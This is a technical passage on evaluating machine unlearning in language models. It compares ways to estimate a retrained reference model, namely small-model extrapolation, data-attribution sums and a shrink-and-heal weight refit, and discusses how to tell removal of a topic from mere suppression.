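Marosi and Antal tested the accuracy of this method by using trends measured in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how far reduced training would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models. The average error was 0.058 nats of background loss. But the larger models' training data still included 5 to 30 percent of the examples, so this didn't test complete ignorance. The formula for odds, without any fitting, worked well for check in chess and for capitals at 7 billion parameters. For five other skills in small models it was typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, and for a sixth by more than 5. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put the predicted probability in the example anywhere from 0.08 to 0.30.

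A tested model that scores above such a range very likely retains some of the topic, while one that scores within it answers about as well as an ignorant model might. The small models can also provide a rough standard for relearning. Marosi and Antal fitted a line to the amount of training needed for relearning in models with up to 431 million parameters. For capitals at 7 billion parameters, the measured amount was 0.28 to 1.45 times what the line predicted. If a tested model relearned ten times faster than the line predicts, suppression would be the most likely explanation, at least for a topic on which the line had proved reliable.

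### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Other methods try to predict what a retrained model would answer without training one. Data attribution estimates how much each training document changed a given output. If *a*_i is the estimated effect of document *i* on an output *s*, such as the log-probability of "propolis", the prediction for a model trained without the forget set *F* is

*s*_retrained ≈ *s* − Σ_(i in F) *a*_i

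The sum assumes that the effects are independent, which is a poor assumption for a broad topic. If 40,000 documents all explain what propolis is, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, and adding up 40,000 tiny effects can badly underestimate the effect of deleting them all. The predicted reference would then score too high on questions about propolis. Unless someone has checked the predictions against models retrained without similarly large groups of documents, they are best used to choose which topics or questions to test with a real control run.

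Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, use a cheap refit instead. It needs the weights from before the model learned the topic (θ_b) and the weights from afterwards (θ₀):

1. Move the weights part of the way back, to θ₀ − ρ(θ₀ − θ_b). With ρ = 1/2, this undoes half of everything the model learned in between.
2. Train briefly on the retain set. This restores what the remaining data can teach, but not what only the forget set taught.
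3. Measure how each log-probability changed, and divide the change by ρ to estimate the full effect of never having had the forget set.

The estimate would be exact if the model's outputs changed linearly with its weights and the training in step 2 ran to completion, but neither condition holds in practice. On TOFU's invented authors, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 32 steps of retraining, the method recovered 1.9 nats per token of a true difference of 2.45, or nearly 80 percent. It also raised the log-probability of correct answers by 0.96 nats for authors that no model had trained on, so researchers should run never-taught facts through the same procedure to measure this drift.

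If the estimated reference loss is too low, the tested model seems to have lost more of the topic than it has. In the earlier pandemic example, the loss rose from 0.5 to 3.5 nats after continued training on filtered text, and an ignorant model would have had a loss of 6.3 nats. If the refit captured 78 percent of the difference between 0.5 and 6.3 nats here too, it would put the reference at about 5.0 nats. The removal share would then be 67 percent instead of 52 percent.

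Luong and Chen used the estimate as a training target, recalculated it in each of four rounds, and came much closer to the retrained model. On average across four measures of forgetting, their model was within 0.019 of the retrained one, compared with 0.071 for the next-best method. The finished model could stand in for the reference when judging a different intervention, such as filtered continuation, but not when judging itself. Its own knowledge may also be partly suppressed, although in a relearning test on half of the forgotten authors, it stayed within 0.008 of a retrained model given the same training.

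The method's main restriction is that it needs weights from before the topic appeared. Luong and Chen limit it to knowledge from an identifiable fine-tuning stage. It might extend to a model like ChronoGPT, with the 2019 checkpoint as θ_b and later text without the pandemic as the retain set, though nobody appears to have tried this. Beekeeping has no usable earlier checkpoint, so of these substitutes, only the small models can be used to measure the distance to ignorance.
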